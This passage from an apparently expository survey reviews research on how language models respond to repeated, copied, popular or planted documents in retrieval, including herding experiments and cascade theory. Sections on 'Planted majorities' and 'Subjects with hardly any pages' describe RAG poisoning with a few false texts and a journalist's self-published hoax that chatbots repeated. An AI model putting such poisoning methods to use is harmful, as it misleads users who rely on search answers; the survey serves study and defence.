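With about 200 questions in each of the opposing-evidence tests, each flip rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The gap between two rates has a margin of about nine points if the samples are independent. Gemini's gap of 11.9 points exceeds that margin, DeepSeek's 8.9 is borderline, and the gaps for Llama and Qwen could be chance. The comparison is more precise if both tests used the same questions. All four gaps also go in the same direction, which is some evidence that they are not just chance.

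The comparison may also have put the distinct documents at a disadvantage. An average question has only four or five documents on each side, so they could run out well before ten, whereas a program can keep producing paraphrases. Three quarters of the documents in GroupQA are rated "weak". One of the "no" documents on whether diamond mining helps local economies is just an entry from a bibliography. A clear paragraph repeated several times could well sway a model more than one clear paragraph followed by several that hardly address the question.

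Many of the questions have no agreed answer, so GroupQA measures influence rather than accuracy, and a flipped answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The tests with only opposing documents are also deliberately extreme. With the full, mixed set of documents, 79% to 90% of answers stayed the same. The models agreed with the majority of their documents 68% to 73% of the time, but they might have given many of those answers without the documents.

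Naphade also concludes that documents influence larger models less, but this needs confirmation. A curve fitted to ten models implies that documents shift the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter model by about 12 percentage points on average, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.7 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

### The same source twice

Naphade removed the source names, so nothing directly indicated to the models that two paragraphs came from the same place. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) supplied the names. They gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that conflicted on one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person.

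When each side had one table, most models favoured a government agency or newspaper over a private individual or social media user. All 13 models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A popularity signal in the text can therefore influence a model that has no other information about the source.

The researchers then set social media users against a government agency in three ways:

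- Two copies of a table, each under a different user's name, shifted the probabilities towards the users' answer by 34 percentage points on average.
- Two copies under the same user's name shifted them by 30 points.
- A single table with both users' names above it shifted them by only 6 points.

Every model switched to the users' side in the first two cases and stayed with the government in the third. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered far more than the number of people behind it. This is better evidence than GroupQA that repetition itself can change an answer, because the copies were identical.

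It also shows that repetition can sway models even when the context contains a disagreement. The people were invented and the two answers were equally plausible, so the models had little else to base a choice on. They also had to choose without reasoning first. Telling them that simple repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore their original preference.

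### Three newspapers, one story

In practice, copies usually appear under different names. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-identical article from another outlet. Most of the copying came from news agencies, syndication and papers with the same owner.

They then asked four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true, and varied the reports that backed each claim. The reports came from different invented outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

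| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no information showing that these claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so a high acceptance rate is not an error in itself. The useful comparison is between columns, because three copies of a report should persuade a model about as much as one.

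Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly failed this test, and the note about the shared source did not significantly change their responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so copies could do little further harm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with identical copies, since the rise in its acceptance rate from 64% for a single report to 76% could be chance. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, although anyone can reword a story. It overreacted to the note that the three reports shared a source: its acceptance rate fell to zero, when it should have returned to 64%. With the note, the model also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim instead of a correction to the number of independent reports.

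The number of outlets affected Llama 3.2 more than the number of copies did. When all three copies came from one outlet, it accepted none of the claims. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that a model of the same family and size favoured a claim repeated under one name. The results may differ because their models had to choose between two claims, while the models here had to judge only one.

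Adding more copies of a claim didn't always make models more likely to accept it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) shows mathematically that a model's internal state settles as an assertion is repeated, so later copies change it less and less. That would explain why acceptance might level off, but not why it dropped in Llama 3.2 and phi4.

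### Repetition doesn't help a model find a fact

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) report an experiment that seems to contradict these findings. They asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, using only documents that supported the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of the questions correctly when given one document and 72% when given either five copies or five paraphrases of it. It answered 88% correctly when given five documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. The other three models also gained far more from variety than from repetition.

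Nothing in these documents disputed the answer, so the models only had to find it. A different passage might make the answer clearer in a way that rereading the same one doesn't. Ross and colleagues argue that variety itself helped, because accuracy still rose when they excluded documents that contained the words of the answer. But the kind of document also made a large difference. Averaged across the models, an encyclopedia entry on its own led to the right answer 80% of the time, and a social media post 53% of the time, so adding more kinds of document raises the chance that at least one is easy to use.

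The experiments are compatible because finding an answer in a text is a different task from deciding whether to believe it, but they show that repetition does not always sway models. The effect also varies between models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed models a simulated social media feed that kept repeating one statement. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B later rated that statement as more true than new ones, Llama-3.1-8B rated it as slightly more true, and GPT-5-nano did not.

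All the models in these experiments were well behind the best ones available in December 2026. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano suggest that newer models may be less influenced by exact copies, but Gemini's response to different wordings suggests that the problem may persist.

### Order, reasoning and what models report

Moving a document to the front has a smaller effect than repeating it. When the four models Naphade tested read one document on each side, all of them were more likely to keep their original answer if the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5 percentage points. In Chen and Koudas's citation experiment, the effect was larger in one small model and absent in another.

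In GroupQA, asking the models to reason step by step after they had answered shifted their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. Naphade takes this to mean that the reasoning merely justified answers the models had already reached. The test shows that the models rarely changed their answers when asked to reconsider, but a model that reasons through its documents before answering might weigh them differently.

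Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model picked the right one on 26% of 200 questions, which is better than the 11% or so expected from guessing among nine documents, but still wrong on most questions. The test was harsh, because the most influential document may lead by only a tiny margin when none has much influence. Still, a model that cites a careful root-digging experiment as its main source may have relied more on the seven pages that repeat the tip.

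### When built-in knowledge or the user wins

Documents have less influence when a model's confidence in its own answer is high. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, using retrieved documents with altered facts. Models that had answered correctly without the document switched to its wrong answer more than 60% of the time. They were more likely to keep their own answer when their confidence in it was high, and when the altered value was wildly implausible.

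Metales and colleagues found similar resistance in somewhat newer models. When three identical reports contradicted a well-known fact, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the false claim 31% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16% of the time. For invented people, whom the models knew nothing about, the rates were 100% and 76%.

This resistance also blocks good evidence. The two Gemini models accepted only 39% and 11% of the reports that the researchers counted as legitimate updates to known facts. A model that learned from botany texts that dandelions regrow from the root might hold out just as firmly against a new study showing that the texts were wrong as against seven pages of bad advice.

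A user's claims can also outweigh the documents. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that six widely used models tended to favour the user's claims over retrieved information, even when the user was wrong. They call this authority bias. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a related weakness. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions about recent news correctly. When the question contained a subtle error, such as the wrong person or date, Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%, close to the roughly 17% expected from guessing among the six options.

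An accurate document can correct for a user's mistaken assumption, though. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked models whether various medical treatments work, using questions with known answers. Without documents, GPT-4.1 was right on 89% of neutrally worded questions but only 67% of questions that assumed the wrong answer, for example by attributing a false claim to the user's doctor. With one accurate document, it was right on 93% of the misleading questions, and GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did even better.

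Authority bias could help a user who has sound private evidence, such as a laboratory soil report that contradicts what most gardening sites recommend, but it hurts a gardener who asks why vinegar kills dandelion roots, because the question assumes something false.

### Planted majorities

Someone who wants a system to give a particular answer can create the majority deliberately. In an early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia added five false texts per question to collections of millions, and the systems then gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The models included PaLM 2 and GPT-4, both now old.

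Five false texts are a negligible share of millions, but these systems normally retrieve only five documents per question, so the false texts could fill the whole context. An attacker therefore needs only a majority of the documents the retriever selects.

Amirshahi and colleagues tested whether false documents mislead models in medicine, where developers have tried hard to prevent misinformation. They used false pages written by AI and pages that expert assessors had judged helpful or harmful. The table shows how often three models took the right position on 27 neutrally worded questions about general medical treatments.

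| Model | No document | One helpful document | One harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 98% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 99% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 97% | 36% |

The figures without documents are rough because they depend on only 27 answers per model, but the fall is far too large to be chance. The models answered most questions correctly without documents, yet a single harmful page led them away from the right answer more than half the time. People wrote the harmful pages in this table. An AI model wrote the most damaging pages in the study from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

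The models did much better when the context also included helpful documents, which agrees with Naphade's finding on mixed evidence. They also resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than misinformation about other treatments, and the researchers suggest this is because developers had trained them more thoroughly on that subject. The danger is therefore greatest when the model knows little about a subject and the context includes false pages but no helpful ones.

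### Subjects with hardly any pages

On an obscure subject, a single page can have as much influence as a majority. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the false information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* stresses how obvious the hoax was, but there was no genuine page about bixonimania for a retriever to find, and no doctor had any reason to write one saying it wasn't real.

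The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried something similar in 2026 and described the results in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, ranking technology journalists by skill at competitive hot dog eating. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact. He also invented several traffic officers famous for their hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched Google for them during the interview, its AI Overview described two of them by name.

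The systems had only one source here, so they weren't following a majority. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for the subject, which made it easy for one page to dominate. Believing the only available source can be reasonable, but the systems were wrong to state the claim flatly, without telling users that it came from a single page whose author had ranked himself first.

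This can matter for more ordinary questions, because companies also publish rankings of their own products. Germain mentioned a study of searches for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a page where a company had ranked itself first.

A later attempt to replace Germain's claim suggests that an early claim can be hard to displace. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article claiming she had won a later hot dog contest, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because more pages now mentioned his claim, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which explained that it was made up. This is one anecdote, and nobody tested his explanation. If he is right, a page written to expose a false claim can help keep it in chatbots' answers.

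## When AI outputs shape later choices and sources

An AI answer can change the evidence available for the next one. When models rate or recommend things, later models may see the resulting counts. When people believe an answer, they may repeat it on web pages that search systems later retrieve. Researchers have run the whole loop through counts, but only in experiments. They have measured parts of the loop through web pages and modelled the rest.

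### Music Lab with language models

In the original Music Lab experiment, showing people download counts made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues reported a new version with language models in place of people. The researchers generated 48 new songs, which were unlikely to have been in any model's training data, and gave the models titles and lyrics but no audio.

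Each simulated listener, or agent, was a separate request to a model and had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent saw all 48 titles and chose four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent started.

The researchers ran 17 parallel worlds for each of 13 models:

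- one independent baseline of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts next to titles in random order
- eight worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts and a list with the most recommended song at the top

The four-song limit works much like a retriever's short list, since an agent can't recommend a song it didn't pick, however good the lyrics. An agent that has seen only titles can reasonably go by the counts. But if later agents do the same, the counts end up reflecting what a few early agents happened to pick.

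Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and its smaller version GPT-5 nano. The other eight, which answered directly, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B.

### Measuring how far a world drifts

The main measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, shows how far the recommendations in one world depart from the independent baseline. If a song's share of recommendations is p in that world and q in the baseline, then

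KL = sum over all songs of p ln(p/q)

This is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The second measure, unpredictability, is the gap between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs.

Suppose there are only two songs, A and B, and each gets half the recommendations in the baseline. If A gets 80% in a world where agents see counts, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. The table shows three possible outcomes for two such worlds.

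| Share of song A in world 1 | Share of song A in world 2 | Average KL divergence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the counts change the result, but a rerun would produce the same winner. In the third row, the winner depends on chance and could change in a rerun. A retriever has data from only one world, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

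### How the models compared with people

All 13 models drifted from their baselines when they saw counts. Their average KL divergence was about nine times that of people when the titles were in random order, and four times when they were ordered by popularity. In the popularity-ordered worlds, GPT-5 drifted about as far as people did, and Gemma 3 4B drifted more than eight times as far.

Without counts, the results were very stable. When the researchers randomly split a model's baseline agents in half, the two halves gave almost the same shares. With counts, the models that answered directly were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people, and the reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable. In the popularity-ordered worlds, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

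The next table covers the popularity-ordered worlds. The first column of figures shows the correlation between songs' shares and the baseline, where 1 is perfect. The second shows how closely the choices of the first 30 agents, or people, matched those of everyone after them.

| Who chose | Match with the baseline | Match between the first 30 and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
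| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | over 0.99 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents effectively determined the ranking for the other 690, and that ranking had little to do with what the model chose when it was shown no counts.

More capable models drifted less. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmark tests. The rank correlation between score and drift was −0.85 when popularity set the order and −0.55 when the order was random, though the weaker correlation could just about be chance. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so we can't tell from thirteen models whether reasoning or general ability made the difference. The experiment included none of the strongest models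 of December 2026, which may herd less on a task like this.

Being less prone to herding did not make models better at recovering from it. The researchers used van de Rijt's test of whether choices move towards the baseline over time. People's choices had nearly always done so, but the models' choices moved in either direction, and in the popularity-ordered worlds the average change was close to zero. Models such as GPT-5 had less to correct because their choices were still fairly close to the baseline. The others might have recovered in a longer run.

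A song's position in the list doesn't seem to explain the herding. In the baseline, most models chose about equally from all parts of the randomly ordered list, whereas people favoured the top. The models therefore seem to have responded to the counts, and popularity came up in every log of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Letting agents choose 12 songs instead of four reduced both drift and unpredictability but didn't eliminate them.

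The comparison with people is rough because people in 2006 heard real music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The models might also have recognised the famous experimental design. The comparisons among models are more reliable because they all did the same task. However, each world contained copies of a single model, and a mixture of models might not herd in the same way.

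The biggest difference between this experiment and an AI answering a factual question is that songs are a matter of taste. The results show that agents abandoned the choices they would have made independently, but not that those choices were better. A model choosing between "Neon Garden" and "Velvet Web" has almost no evidence to weigh against a vote count, while a model asked whether vinegar kills dandelions can use some botany.

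### A theorem for agents that reason correctly

Cascades can also form among model agents that weigh evidence correctly. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, proved this for agents that decide one after another. Each agent receives a private text, which a language model reduces to a simple reading, such as "works" or "doesn't work". A separate program combines this reading with the public belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The agent then announces the decision with the lowest expected loss. Later agents see that decision but not the text behind it.

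By the theorem, such agents enter an information cascade with probability one after a finite number of decisions. This is the gardeners' cascade with a language model running each gardener's test, and the theorem needs similar assumptions. It assumes that the truth stays fixed, the agents' texts are independent, and everyone knows how accurate the readings are. It also assumes a limited number of possible readings, which caps how strong any one agent's evidence can be.

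Suppose there are two answers, equally bad to get wrong, and each reading is right 80% of the time. One reading can change the odds by at most a factor of four, so a cascade starts once the public belief in either answer reaches 80%. If each reading is right 90% of the time, the cascade starts at 90%. A more accurate model therefore delays the cascade and makes it more likely to be correct.

The theorem still holds if each agent can also see the readings of a fixed number of agents just before it, so sharing a little evidence delays the cascade but doesn't prevent it. An agent that sees the last two readings as well as its own has three, which together can shift the odds by 64 to 1. The public belief must then reach 98.5% before the agent ignores all three.

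Jain and Krishnamurthy illustrate this with agents that used Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, to decide from a series of posts whether a user was spreading hate speech. The readings were right 80% of the time, but one of the two runs they show settled on the wrong verdict. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens. The theorem also depends on the program that applies Bayes' rule. A language model that reads other agents' decisions without such a program might follow them more or less than the rule requires, as the song experiment suggests.

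A corollary of the theorem covers agents that pass on text by word of mouth. Only the first agent in each chain sees new evidence, and each agent writes a new text for the next. These chains also end in cascades. Jain and Krishnamurthy also describe agents that update at different times and may receive a public belief that already includes their own earlier reading. An agent that then uses that reading again counts the same evidence twice.

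### Predicting a herd from a single agent

If a model's response to other agents' choices is stable, researchers should be able to measure it one request at a time and calculate from that what a whole population will do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested this with mistral:7b, a small open model. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, then decided whether to share it. The prompt told each agent that it was a user trying to maximise engagement.

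Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many accounts it followed as well as the proportion of them that had shared it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Content mattered most when an agent followed few accounts. When one of three accounts had shared a post, the agent shared the one supporting gun rights 82% of the time and any of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

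Agents decided again whether to share the post each time another account they followed shared it, so small chances added up. If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one account has shared, 20% after two and 30% after three, the chance that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

When Baumann and Starnini put the measured responses into a standard theory of cascades, the predictions closely matched simulations in which the model made every decision for 1,000 agents. The match was much worse when the researchers averaged over how many accounts an agent followed. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, the predicted cascade size was then off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post.

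So a test that shows a model only that 20% of others chose something may be a poor guide to how a large group of such models would behave. This success also came under easy conditions. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, the networks were artificial, and the results cover one weak model and four posts. Even so, the measurements took about two million requests per post.

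### From an answer to a page and back

The loop through web pages has more steps. Someone has to accept an AI answer and publish it, a retriever has to find the page, and a model has to use it. None of the studies below follows a real claim through all of these steps. The hot dog hoax comes closest, but it is a single anecdote.

The loop is more dangerous if people stop checking answers. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated people who repeatedly chose between solving a task themselves, accepting an AI answer unchecked and checking it. In the model, people reliably learn whether the AI was right only when they check, and seeing others accept answers unchecked makes that choice more attractive.

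Biswas scored each task 1 if a person accepted a wrong answer unchecked, one half if the answer was partly right, and 0 otherwise. The average score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 once people responded to their neighbours' visible habits. When people only learned from each other's experiences, their trust in the AI became more similar, but the average score hardly changed. Making checking visible as well reversed the rise.

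The simulation contains no data from real people, and it assumes that people are influenced by others' habits. But it shows how private evidence could disappear, since people who stop checking have nothing first-hand to publish.

### AI-written pages among the sources

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an audit from May 2026, measured how often AI search systems cite pages written by AI. The researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using the same websites as ordinary users. The systems cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and a detection program called Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-written.

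The systems differed a great deal. AI-written pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's.

These figures are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts the researchers generated with recent models, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate assumes AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm.

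The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, and 59% of websites received only one. The Gini index, which is 0 when every website gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single website gets them all, was 0.68 overall. For individual systems, it ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT.

Most AI-written pages were scattered across less-cited websites, and the 25 most cited websites supplied only 2.9% of them. Counting each website as a separate source can therefore mislead, because differently worded pages about vinegar on ten small websites look like ten sources even if the same AI system wrote them all from the same popular thread. The audit did not check whether the AI-written pages agreed with each other or where their claims came from.

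AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong. They can contain first-hand evidence, as when a gardener digs up roots for a month and asks a chatbot to write up her notes. Some of the pages that Pangram flagged were on PubMed Central, an archive of research papers. The audit therefore shows that AI text is often used as a source, but not that AI search answers are.

### A loop closed in simulation

*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates what happens when a model's answers become sources for its later answers. A model answers a question from a set of web pages, and the researchers then have it expand its answer into an online article without changing the answer. They either replace the original pages with these articles or add the articles to the available sources, then ask the question again. They never retrain the model, so its earlier answers can affect later ones only through the context. The responses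 collapse when the model retrieves documents it wrote itself.

This is a full loop from answer to source to answer, but the researchers carried out the middle step themselves. On the web, someone would have to publish the article, and it would have to compete with other pages, including any new first-hand ones.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) focuses on that competition. Its researchers collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added AI-written pages over 20 rounds. They prepared the added pages in two separate pools, one of good quality and one deliberately abusive. The experiment therefore tests how AI pages crowd into search results, not how a system's own answers come back to it.

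### An AI that learns from its readers

The long-run effects of such a loop are beyond any experiment so far, but theory can show what they depend on. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse an AI system that learns from what people believe while people learn from the system. Each person starts with one noisy estimate of some quantity, such as the share of dandelions that survive vinegar. Without the AI, people keep averaging the beliefs of those they listen to. If person i gives person j's belief the weight Tᵢⱼ, then

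pᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t)

The AI adds two equations. Its output a is a mixture of its previous output and a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and each person then mixes that output with what other people believe:

a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

Here αᵢ is the weight of person i's beliefs in the AI's training data, and βᵢ is how much that person relies on the AI. The AI keeps a fraction ρ of its old output at each step, so a low ρ means its output refreshes quickly.

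In this model, everyone ends up with the same belief. Since all the starting estimates are equally good, the best possible result is their simple average. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between the final belief and that average. The AI improves learning if it makes this gap smaller.

Suppose one group of gardeners is twice as large as another, and links within a group are four times as likely as links between groups. The larger group's evidence should determine 67% of the final belief. Without AI, it determines 75%, because the group's members keep hearing their own group's view. The table applies the paper's formula to an AI that gives everyone equal weight in training.

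| Reliance on the AI | Larger group's influence without AI | With a fast AI (ρ = 0.5) | With a slow AI (ρ = 0.9) | Correct influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 75% | 71% | 69% | 67% |
| 5% in the larger group, 80% in the smaller | 75% | 76% | 71% | 67% |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, it helps at either speed. In the second row, the larger group barely uses the AI and keeps repeating its own view. A fast AI picks up that view and passes it to the smaller group, which relies on the AI so heavily that its own findings lose influence. A slow AI stays close to its first output for longer, and that output is an average of everyone's estimates from before they influenced each other.

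The paper's main theorem generalises the second row. Developers rarely know how separated the groups are or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that would improve learning across a wide range of separation and at every level of reliance. They find a range of such weights if the AI refreshes more slowly than a certain threshold, but essentially none if it refreshes faster.

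A slower AI isn't always better, however, because it preserves its first snapshot, including any bias in how that snapshot was taken. With 20% reliance in both groups and 90% of the training weight on the larger group, that group's influence would be 81% with the fast AI and 86% with the slow one.

### Whose beliefs the AI learns from

When both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the larger group too much training weight always makes learning worse. If that group is r times the size of the other, too much means a share above r²/(r² + 1), which is 80% for a group twice the size. Above that limit, the harm grows as the groups become more separate. A system trained on the most active forums could easily exceed the limit.

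Giving the smaller group more than half the weight does not reliably improve learning. If people rely on the AI only a little, it helps when the groups are moderately separate. When the groups mix freely, it overcorrects, because the larger group had little excess influence. It also does harm when the groups hardly mix, because too little of the larger group's evidence gets through to balance the AI's bias.

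The model leaves out two drawbacks of slow refreshing. No new evidence arrives after the start, so refreshing slowly never leaves the AI out of date. The AI's first output also draws on independent estimates, whereas real training data come from a web where people have been copying each other for decades. The paper models training, not retrieval, but a system that searches the live web would presumably be at the fast end of the scale.

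Acemoglu and colleagues also consider replacing the single AI with several specialised ones. Suppose one group of gardeners has first-hand evidence about dandelions and the other about moss. Two systems, each trained only on the group that has tested its subject, improve learning on both subjects at any refresh speed. If one system with a single set of training weights replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one subject, because weights that suit dandelions don't suit moss. The specialised systems work only if someone knows which gardeners tested each subject, and if each group relies on its own system more than the other group does.

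## Retrieving independent and overlooked evidence

An answering system can look for evidence that people hadn't seen when they voted a vinegar tip to the top of a thread. Cascade theory suggests what to look for, because it identifies kinds of information that keep a group from settling on a wrong answer or lead the group to drop it later. The table pairs five of these kinds with a step a retriever could take.

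| What helps in theory | What a retriever could do | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New public evidence | Look for primary records and measurements | Theory, experiments with people, language models given an accurate page |
| Early movers who can't see each other | Reserve places for sources that didn't see the popular claim | Theory, one small experiment with people |
| Getting people to explore | Give some places to randomly chosen documents | Theory, one test with people |
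| Knowing who copied whom | Trace copies to their origin | Statistical theory, language models told that sources overlap |
| Dissent from well-informed people | Search for documents that dispute the claim | Theory, language models given both sides |

In the language-model experiments, researchers picked the documents themselves, so the results bear on how models use independent and overlooked evidence when they are given it. Concluding that a retriever can find this evidence is an inference.

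### Going back to the measurements

A cascade rests on so little evidence that one new public test can break it. But if testing costs anything, Bob has no reason to run a test after Ann has posted. Even a failed test would only bring him to fifty-fifty, so no result could make contradicting her the better choice. Nobody after him tests either, so the whole line relies on Ann. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this happens however small the cost is.

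Errors in copying make things worse. If Ann's test is right 70% of the time and everyone misreads her post in the same way 5% of the time, those who copy her are right 68% of the time, less often than if they had tested for themselves. If each person copies only the previous person, accuracy falls to 66% at the second copy and 65% at the third.

A retriever can skip the copies. For the vinegar question, it would first identify the observation that would settle the matter, which is whether treated roots send up new leaves weeks later. It would then search for reports of that observation instead of pages that match the question's wording. If a page mentions a trial, the retriever would open the trial report.

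One experiment with people supports the theory behind this. Fiore and Morone's *Is playing alone in the darkness sufficient to prevent informational cascades?* describes how Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1998) gave a second private signal to participants who had to decide just after a cascade formed. Fewer cascades appeared, and the better-informed participants broke up some that had already started. For language models, the closest evidence is the medical experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, in which one helpful page made models more accurate. The helpful pages were good web pages, but not necessarily primary records.

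This design needs more searches and more reading, and nobody may have published a careful trial of a household remedy. A primary record can also be wrong, and good evidence can discourage people from producing more. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model of online reviews in which more accurate reviews sometimes make a wrong cascade more likely, because people stop using their own information sooner. If every AI answer quoted the same early trial, fewer gardeners might check it.

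### Reserving places for sources that did not see the crowd

Both 1992 papers that founded cascade theory suggested keeping the first few people apart so that their choices would reveal what they knew. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) called such people guinea pigs and asked when making some people decide early benefits a planner who wants everyone to choose well, and when it benefits a firm with something to sell. He argues that the benefit to firms can explain some of their spending on promotion.

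If the first four gardeners post their results without seeing each other's posts, the chance that the line settles on the right answer rises from 75% to 85%. With ten such gardeners, it is 93%.

Isolating people can make them less likely to be right, though it helps the rest of the group. Fiore and Morone simulated groups with signals that were right 75% of the time, and found that the best number to isolate was four in a group of ten and six in a group of twenty. In the group of ten, isolation did not affect the first two people. It cut the third and fourth people's chance of being right from 80% to 75%, and raised the other six people's from about 81% to 90% or more.

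They then tried it with students, using one group of ten for each version and 20 rounds per group. Correct herds rose from 10 rounds to 13, and wrong herds from none to two. This is weak support, because luck in the signals could explain much of the difference. The first person in line saw nobody else's choice in either version, yet was right in 45% of rounds in the ordinary version and 85% in the other.

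A retriever could reserve some places for documents whose writers couldn't have copied the popular claim. If a gardening tip about vinegar became popular in 2019, the system could keep two of its ten places for pages from before then, pages in languages where the tip hasn't spread, or measurements by people who had no reason to read gardening forums. These documents already exist, so nobody has to be kept from seeing the tip. However, they would take two places from newer or more relevant pages.

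It is hard to establish that sources are independent. Websites change the dates on their pages, and pages from 2015 and 2019 may have taken the same tip from the same book. Asking one model the same question ten times in separate sessions doesn't give independent answers either, because all ten come from the same training.

The system also needs to know which sources are independent. In a model by Bohren, described in the survey, some people decide without looking at anyone else's choices, but nobody can tell who they are. If everyone estimates roughly correctly how common such people are, the independent choices eventually overturn a wrong consensus. If everyone greatly overestimates how common they are, the group can become certain of a wrong answer. If everyone greatly underestimates it, beliefs never settle, because a few contrary choices are enough to upset any consensus.

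### Giving one place in ten to chance

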